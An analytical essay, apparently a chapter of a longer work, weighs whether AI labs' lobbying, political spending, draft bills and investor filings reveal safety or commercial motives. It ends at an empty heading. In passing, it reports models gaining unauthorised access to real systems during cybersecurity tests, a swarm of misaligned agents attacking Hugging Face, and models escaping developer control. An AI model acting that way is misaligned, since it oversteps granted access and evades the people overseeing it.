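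## Lobbying: who would carry the burden of the rules a company asks for?

A company that limits its own model bears at least part of the burden, but when it asks for a law, other companies may bear most of it. An observer therefore needs to know whom the law would cover and how much each of them would have to change. This information is usually in the bill's thresholds, exemptions and enforcement clauses, and rarely in press statements.

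### Who the laws cover and who wanted them

The table gives the public positions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and in OpenAI.

| Law | Who it covers | What the companies sought |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, never became law) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications of them | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then leaned in favour |
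| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead. Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz objected to states regulating how companies develop models |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, later amended) | Large frontier developers, now those above $500 million in revenue | Andreessen Horowitz fought it. Anthropic criticised an early version. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law once the governor signed it |
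| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers | Anthropic's draft federal bill would override it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Many uses of AI, with extra duties for models above 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI and Google argued against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Both later signed the EU's code of practice, as did Anthropic. Meta refused |
| Federal drafts (2026) | Large developers | OpenAI published a blueprint and Anthropic circulated a bill. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had already pressed for federal law to override state rules |

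The state laws have become stricter. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also preempt, or override, state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors introduced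 a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI told California in 2024 that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. If that was its real reason for opposing SB 1047, it should have supported comparable federal rules. In March 2025 it instead asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, which cast doubt on that reason. Its June 2026 blueprint is more consistent with it. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes its "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. But several states had passed such laws by then, so OpenAI was no longer choosing between a federal rule and no rule.

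Anthropic's record on SB 1047 poses problems for both its critics and its defenders. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a planned new regulator and to stop the state from suing developers before any harm had happened. Legislators made most of the changes, and Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic's changes lightened the burden on every covered developer, whereas a company hoping to exclude rivals would have had more reason to keep the heavier version, provided its rivals found it harder to meet. It is also not obvious that a company worried about catastrophes would want the state to wait for one before suing, although Anthropic argued that safety science was too young for detailed rules.

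### What a $500 million threshold rules out

A revenue threshold can exempt startups from laws that opponents often say will crush them. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and the law applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The cost would ruin a company with $5 million in sales, but that company would be exempt. The smallest company covered would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance, while a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01%. Relative to revenue, the burden is a hundred times heavier for the smaller company, but spending 1% of revenue seldom closes a business.

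Amodei has long asked for exemptions for smaller companies. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly stresses the need to reduce hurdles for those not working at the frontier. This counts against the simplest accusation of regulatory capture, that Anthropic wants audits because startups can't afford them. It doesn't fully clear Anthropic, because Stigler found that small firms often win exemptions even from regulation that large firms want.

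Second-rank labs have the most to fear from the threshold. A lab reaches $500 million in revenue at about the time it starts to take customers from the leaders, and it then has the same duties as a company a hundred times its size. Phasing the duties in as revenue grows would lighten the burden on these labs. A leading lab that supported this change would be helping the competitors most likely to catch up with it.

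Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A lab could raise billions from investors, sell nothing, and train a model as capable as Claude. Anthropic's June framework also applies to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would cover such a lab. The danger justifies including these companies, but a lab with that much money is also a future competitor.

Who carries the burden depends heavily on what counts as revenue. California counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, while Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the bill Anthropic circulated combines a $500 million revenue test with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. Sacks's complaint that 10²⁵ would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley is weak if only AI revenue counts,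 but much stronger if all revenue does, because many established software companies pass $500 million and training keeps getting cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $20 million today would cost less than $5 million in four years.

A law may also hurt startups that it exempts. Many build their products on open-weight models published by large companies, and they would lose those models if a law made Meta stop publishing weights. Opponents of SB 1047 raised this problem about its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so legislators limited the requirement to copies that the developer controls. The issue will return, since Anthropic now says states should keep a role in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. If a closed lab asked for the same exception,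 it would be protecting a substitute for its own product, which would be good evidence that it wasn't trying to get rid of open models.

### OpenAI in Brussels

A company can ask for different rules in private than it supports in public. In May 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. A month later, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to make its AI Act less demanding.

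The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Some drafts might have automatically put general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, in that category. In a September 2022 paper to EU officials, OpenAI argued, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left general-purpose models out of the high-risk category and gave their developers lighter duties. OpenAI told TIME it supported this approach.

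OpenAI's request would have moved the burden from the company that makes the model to the company that uses it. Google and Microsoft had argued for the same thing and would have benefited as much, so OpenAI wasn't raising its rivals' costs. Its customers would have paid more, and many of them were far smaller than OpenAI. A reasonable argument for the arrangement is that a recruitment firm knows it is screening applicants, while the model's developer may not. But the firm can't see how OpenAI trained the model, so it is badly placed to fix a fault in it.

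The Senate testimony and the Brussels paper don't contradict each other outright. Altman wanted licences for models above a high level of capability, while the paper was about GPT-3, which was already two years old. But neither request would have added much to the cost of what OpenAI was selling at the time, a similarity that a reader of the testimony alone would have missed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

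On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its models. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model, for 45 days according to Rijo's headline.

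AI safety advocates were among the angriest critics. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act and argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a long post. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the post and argues with it point by point.

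| Issue | Draft bill | Critics | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Overrides state frontier-AI laws and stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | Takes away powers that states have now | The wording was too imprecise. States should keep a role in evaluator standards and shutdown |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must convince a court, which weighs the harm that blocking would do | The court need not weigh the harm of leaving the model available | The government could abuse the power, but the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it |
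| Risk threshold | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt | Too high, given what happened in the summer | Taken from California law, and probably due for another look |
| Evaluators | They certify themselves, and the department can't set standards for them | They will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits | Later proposals will deal with some remaining problems |

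Cimino compared the blocking procedure to the emergency powers used for unsafe workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a loss of control over AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also points out that the evaluator the lab chose may be the government's only source of information about what is happening inside the lab.

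The theory of raising rivals' costs doesn't explain this draft well. A leading company that wanted to burden its competitors would ask for strict licensing of evaluators and a blocking power that officials could use easily, especially if it expected to satisfy the officials itself. The clauses critics attacked ease the burden on every large lab. Hashim thinks they came from a company trying to protect itself after the government had targeted it. That is plausible, since Anthropic had lost both of its newest models for 18 days in June after a single letter.

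Self-protection is still a commercial motive, and a company whose main concern was stopping dangerous models would probably have written a different blocking clause. But other clauses would burden Anthropic itself. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic does a lot of automated AI research, so a rule about it would burden Anthropic at least as much as most of its competitors.

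Preemption would also mainly help the large labs, because the laws that the draft would override put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Startups would save very little. Cimino replied that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Anthropic's earlier conduct gives some support to this claim, but it doesn't show that the standard in the 2026 draft is strong. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that several larger technology companies reportedly favoured.

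Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz answers that a bill a company circulates is what it is asking for. Legislators tend to bargain down, so a company that wanted a strong law would be unwise to open with a moderate one. It might do so anyway if it thought Congress would otherwise pass nothing. That was a better excuse in June than in October, after a summer of incidents had made strong rules more popular.

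In December Amodei said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft reflects the priorities of Anthropic's lobbyists more than Amodei's. But Congress would have got the lobbyists' version whether or not he had read it, and in October the company was describing it as its own policy.

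Anthropic has promised to revise the preemption clause. The promise is weak evidence of the company's motives because it came under criticism from its own allies. The revised text will be better evidence. If the new clause lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, Anthropic will take on costs and risks that its first version avoided.

### Amodei's list of sacrifices

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered Cimino with nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including the draft bill, the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its weaker promise to delay dangerous models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prints Amodei's reply, a list that includes the biology filters, the delay of Mythos, the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

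Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version than California passed. If true, this would be a good sign of a safety motive, because SB 53's main duties fall on Anthropic and a handful of competitors its own size, so a stricter version would not have hurt startups. The claim would be better evidence if it came from someone else. California legislators and their staff know which amendments Anthropic asked for and could confirm or deny it.

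Amodei conceded that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision on his list. Mowshowitz thinks the costs were substantial, but that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions.

### What policy experts told interviewers

The Brussels paper and the leaked draft were both attempts to get lighter rules, which is what AI policy experts expected companies to want. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 such experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Their main worry was not the kind of capture that Sacks describes, in which rules are too strict for small firms.

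The interviewers also asked how companies influence policy:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers get | 9 |
| Social status of the companies and their people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is hard to detect by comparing a company's position with a bill, because it affects which bills get written. If legislators spend a year on catastrophic risk because the labs talk about it, they may not get round to privacy or competition. The labs' warnings could have this effect whether or not they are sincere, and whether or not the labs support the resulting bill.

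Seventeen interviews can't show how common capture is. The interviewees reported impressions, and people who study AI policy may notice industry influence more readily than other kinds. The study also predates SB 53. But it usefully corrects the American argument about Anthropic, in which people nearly always use "regulatory capture" to mean a rule that is too strict.

### Campaign money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over separate state laws. It began with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Brockman gave as an individual, so his gift isn't evidence of OpenAI's policy, though his position at the company makes it hard to ignore. Meta set up its own political groups and committed $65 million to them, according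 to the New York Times.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards on AI. The group's founders hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total, well below what the other side already had.

None of these gifts is a costly signal. At the valuation investors gave Anthropic in May, $20 million was about 0.002% of the company's value, so the gift would have paid for itself if it had led to a law that raised that value by more than 0.002%. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen Horowitz, whose holdings in AI companies are worth many times what it gave. Since most donors want laws that suit them, campaign money shows which laws a donor wants but reveals very little about the donor's reasons.

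Leading the Future's choice of targets is more informative. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. That law currently doesn't cover companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

### The opponents' interests

Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "Little Tech", meaning startups. If harm to startups explained its opposition to the bills, that opposition should have weakened as the bills came to exempt them. The firm acknowledged that SB 53 made allowances for startups, but still objected that regulating development would burden them and entrench the largest companies.

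That argument had some force against SB 1047, which would have exposed developers of open models to lawsuits and might have led them to release fewer models. It has much less force against SB 53, because having to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents doesn't prevent a company from releasing weights.

Startups' compliance costs are a poor explanation for the firm's opposition to SB 53. The law raises costs for the largest AI companies and hardly anyone else, so an investor who cared only about their smaller competitors should have liked it. The firm also owns part of OpenAI, which makes its opposition easier to understand. It may also have feared that a mild law would lead to harsher ones, or sincerely believed that government should punish harmful uses of AI and leave development alone. The firm's record doesn't show which of these reasons it had.

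The opponents' predictions are easier to check than their motives. In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is only a weak test, because SB 53 is milder than SB 1047. Anyone who makes the same prediction about Illinois's audits should have to say how many companies would leave, and by when.

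### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei (2026) went beyond asking for disclosure and audits and called for slowing the improvement of AI models. His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

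He proposed a plan in three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies:** labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination:** the United States and its allies negotiate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

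Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk also responded favourably, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the supporters. Trent thought the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "functions like a moat".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors without people), and pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Sacks called this second essay regulatory capture.

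The first three principles would cost Anthropic less than they would cost a lab that had done nothing. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and admits evaluators, so a law would add little to its expenses while its competitors caught up. Likewise, the careful firm in the duopoly model gains from a rule only because it had already taken on the cost voluntarily. The speed limits would not give Anthropic this advantage, because nobody keeps to them yet.

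### Whether a slowdown would freeze the leader's position

A general limit on speed keeps companies in their current order, so we have to take seriously Karpf's observation that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Amodei himself writes that a coordinated approach would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would leave the leading lab in front.

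Whether a limit on the pace of improvement helps the leader depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale of ability, its closest competitor is at 80, and a law limits both to gaining 5 points a month.

| Situation | Leader's monthly gain without a limit | Competitor's monthly gain without a limit | Gap after six months, no limit | Gap after six months, both limited to 5 |
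|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor is catching up | 10 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Leader is pulling away | 14 | 10 | 44 | 20 |

In the first situation, the limit keeps the leader from losing most of its lead, so a purely commercial leader would lobby for it. In the second, the limit removes more than half of the gap the leader would have had. If the best AI also does the most to build the next one, as Amodei suggests is starting to happen, the second situation is more likely. A leader that supports the limit then gives up much of its advantage, so its support is better evidence of a safety motive.

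The form of the limit matters as much. Suppose the limit of 5 applies only to models above 100, the leader's level when the law takes effect. The competitor keeps its full speed until it reaches 100. If it was catching up, it gets there in under two months and the gap settles at about 8. If the leader was pulling away, it takes two months and the gap settles at 10. Either way, the law slows the leader first and lets the next lab come close. It also lets more labs reach the dangerous level, so a company might oppose it for safety reasons.

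Under Amodei's proposal, labs would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The wait would be the same for every lab, but the lab with the most useful new model, probably the leader, would lose the most progress. The exact effect depends on which models trigger the wait and whether a lab can keep using its older ones in the meantime.

Anthropic has a safety argument for staying ahead. Amodei thinks a careful lab improves the conduct of other labs by attracting staff and customers they also want, and that this works better when the careful lab is leading. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had said, "you can't do safety from second place". But in a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says the effect still works to some extent for a lab that isn't leading. So by his account, Anthropic could accept a limit that made it lose first place without giving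 up its purpose.

### The cartel objection

Competitors can all profit from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Suppose two labs each spend $30 billion a year on new models and split the customers equally. If both cut their spending to $20 billion, neither loses customers to the other, and each saves $10 billion. The customers get worse models for the same price. This accusation differs from the one about audits and startups because the agreement can work without raising anyone's costs.

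The consumers who sued the labs on 18 September make this charge. They argue that the slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, and want triple damages.

As Stan recounts, the plaintiffs have no leaked documents, so the order of the public statements matters to their case. Two days after Amodei raised the need for an antitrust waiver, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew their conduct was risky, but it doesn't allege that the companies'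 safety fears are fake.

Under US antitrust law, AI labs can campaign together for a compulsory slowdown but run a serious risk if they simply agree on one. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The justices refused to weigh that argument. Competitors who believe that competition is unsafe have to take the matter to Congress and may not settle it among themselves. An earlier decision, about railways that had campaigned for laws against trucks, allows competitors to lobby together for a law even if they want it only to hurt a rival.

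In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, Felstead divides the antitrust dangers of cooperation into restricting output, dividing up markets and sharing information. An agreement on pace belongs to the first group, and exchanging test results belongs to the third. Even modest cooperation is legally uncertain. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation without being sure what they could lawfully share. Lawfare suggests that the government could promise to weigh the benefits of such cooperation against its harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Given the engineers' case, that promise would probably not protect a pause.

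Cartels usually hide, but the labs announced this supposed one in essays and posts. Their openness counts only a little in their favour, because they were also trying to persuade governments and could hardly do so in secret. Embedded evaluators are ambiguous as well, since a cartel and a safety agreement both need some way to catch members that cheat.

How the labs used the savings would be easier to interpret. Amodei wants the extra time for safety research to catch up. In the example, a lab that spent its $10 billion on that research, under rules that let the evaluators check, would earn no more than before. A lab that kept the money would be harder to tell apart from a cartel member, whatever it believed about the danger.

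## Company disclosures: can an outsider check the stated reason?

Outsiders can learn many things only from the lab itself, such as how it would spend the money it saved by slowing down. Most of their evidence comes from documents the companies wrote, and the penalty for a false statement depends on which document contains it. Investors can sue over a misleading securities filing, for example, but a misleading blog post may cause only brief embarrassment.

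| Source | What discourages a false statement | Main weakness as evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings and sworn testimony | Investors' lawsuits, fines, prosecution | Lawyers have reason to include every possible warning |
| Internal messages that come out in court | The writer expected only colleagues to read them | They appear years late, and each side picks its extracts |
| Safety frameworks | Modest fines in some states, lost trust | The company can rewrite them |
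| System cards | Some of the same laws; outside testers may disagree | The company chooses most of the tests |
| Blog posts and interviews | Embarrassment | The company wants to persuade someone |

Internal messages rank high because people seldom write to impress regulators or customers when they expect their messages to stay private. They don't strictly belong in a ranking by penalty, since exaggerating in an internal email doesn't carry a prison sentence.

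The fines for lying about a safety framework are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

Anyone who compared the launch post for Fable 5 with its system card could see that Anthropic had left one of the model's limits out of the post.

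### What Anthropic told investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a Form S-1, which describes its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

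*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warns that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI argues that such warnings used to have little downside for Anthropic, and were even good for its brand, but that in a prospectus they are legal statements for which the company can be held liable.

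That liability falls mostly on companies that leave risks out. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers think there is a 1% chance of an AI accident that would lead investors to sue for $5 billion over a missing warning. Including the warning avoids an expected loss of $50 million, and hardly anyone sues a company for overstating its own risks. Lawyers would therefore include it whether or not the executives believed it, so the extinction warning is only weak evidence that Anthropic's fears are sincere.

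The specific admissions are more useful. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes passages in which the company concedes that people have already got around its safeguards. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic also expects that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline". These admissions hurt a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals. But because the law requires companies to disclose important risks, the admissions are good evidence of the facts without revealing much about anyone's motive.

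Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It also tells them that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills sees this as the tension critics have warned about, which shareholder pressure could make worse.

In the filing, Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons could lead customers to delay or drop purchases, however the lawsuits end. Since competitors could win that business, a wish to weaken them can't explain the restrictions behind the dispute. Anthropic also discusses the customer problems caused by Fable's data retention, which Mowshowitz lists among the reasons its growth slowed. This supports the company's claim in June that the policy had real costs.

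Anthropic described its sacrifices differently to its critics. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted the day after the filing, Amodei called the company's safety decisions "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions could be accurate. If the restrictions cost $500 million a year, Amodei could fairly call them very costly, even though that would be about 0.7% of revenue at the third quarter's rate. An outsider would need the actual figure to judge either description.

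The filing also describes a plan that seems to conflict with Amodei's essays. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. In November, Amodei asked for laws to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A lab that thinks its rivals will do something dangerous unless the law stops everyone might well prepare to do it too. The filing is consistent with the essays on one point. Anthropic tells investors that it will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

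If Anthropic weakens a safeguard after the share sale, it will find it hard to blame shareholders. Its founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the directors. The company's debts and contracts may put more pressure on it than shareholders do. Mills reports $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments even if demand falls.

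Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus written for the public. An S-1 covers public harm mainly where it could lead to losses for the company. A restriction that protects the public at no cost to investors may therefore hardly appear in it.

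### The OpenAI emails

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case revealed messages written before OpenAI had anything to sell.

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about whether to publish everything. He worried that open research would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment.

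The email is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had a safety reason for secrecy long before it had a commercial one. It also shows that the company had a competitive reason for its early openness, which few critics look for. But it doesn't explain OpenAI's later decisions. When the company withheld GPT-4's details in 2023, Sutskever called competition a more important reason than safety.

OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 because it helped the company's defence. Musk's side preferred other documents, such as Brockman's private notes from 2017, which became public in January 2026. In them, Brockman wondered what would get him to $1 billion and worried that a promise to stay a nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if the company changed its structure a few months later. OpenAI complained that Musk had taken the notes out of context. The notes concern the company's structure and Brockman's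 wealth, so they reveal little about why OpenAI restricted any particular model.

The most instructive message may be one from September 2017, in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. "Your stated reasons have changed," they wrote, and they asked whether building advanced AI was really his main motivation. They couldn't tell what his motive was, even though they worked with him and could question him whenever they liked.

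### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

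A safety argument for the clause is that one lab's safeguards achieve less once attackers can use another lab's model. Suppose OpenAI's filters cut the yearly chance of a serious attack from 5% to 1% while no other lab sells such a model. If a rival releases one with no filters, most attackers will use that instead, and OpenAI's filters might cut the chance only from 5% to 4.8%, a twentieth of the earlier reduction.

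The same release makes the lab more likely to lose business over its filters, because customers who dislike them can switch to the rival. A careful lab and a greedy one would therefore both want the clause, and both might use it on the same day. If the rival's popular new model had good safeguards, the greedy lab would still want to loosen its own, but the careful one would have no reason to. The careful lab should also restore its filters if the rival later adds some.

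Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause. Under the October 2024 version, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In the February 2026 revision, Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

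The newer condition fits the safety argument less well, because it could take effect even if the competitor catching up is very careful. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can test whether a rival's model has safeguards but can't test what Anthropic believes about its lead. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had added a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on using models inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, but a company with either motive would value flexibility.

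### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-made content. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* tried to check using public documents. Its four researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described.

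OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, with four. The average was 53%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), all with at least 60%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, scored zero. Most labs have strong reasons to prevent theft, which would endanger the public and take their most valuable property. The low scores therefore probably reflect a lack of disclosure more than weak security. A company may not want to tell thieves how it guards its models, and some of the 11, such as Meta, were publishing their weights anyway.

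The researchers acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. A high score therefore shows that a company is willing to disclose, which is useful, but disclosing good news is easy. An outsider can learn more about motive from commitments that cost a company money and bring it nothing in return.

### Evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic gave the evaluators at METR much more access than the public has. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

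METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capabilities. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

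Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A lab might hide a method that speeds up AI research because it fears a race between careless labs, or because it paid for the method and wants to stay ahead. Either motive would lead it to hide the same paragraphs from the same readers. If a safety-motivated lab would make these redactions with probability 0.8 and a competitively motivated one with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and an observer who started at even odds would assign a 53% probability to the competitive motive.

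An earlier exercise helps to rule out a different suspicion, that Anthropic removes whatever is embarrassing. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study how their internal AI agents might misbehave, and gave it access to their best internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence of misbehaving agents can embarrass a lab but won't help a rival much. Anthropic seems to have removed more when the evidence was useful to competitors. This fits its stated reason, but ordinary commercial secrecy would produce the same pattern.

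### The August risk report

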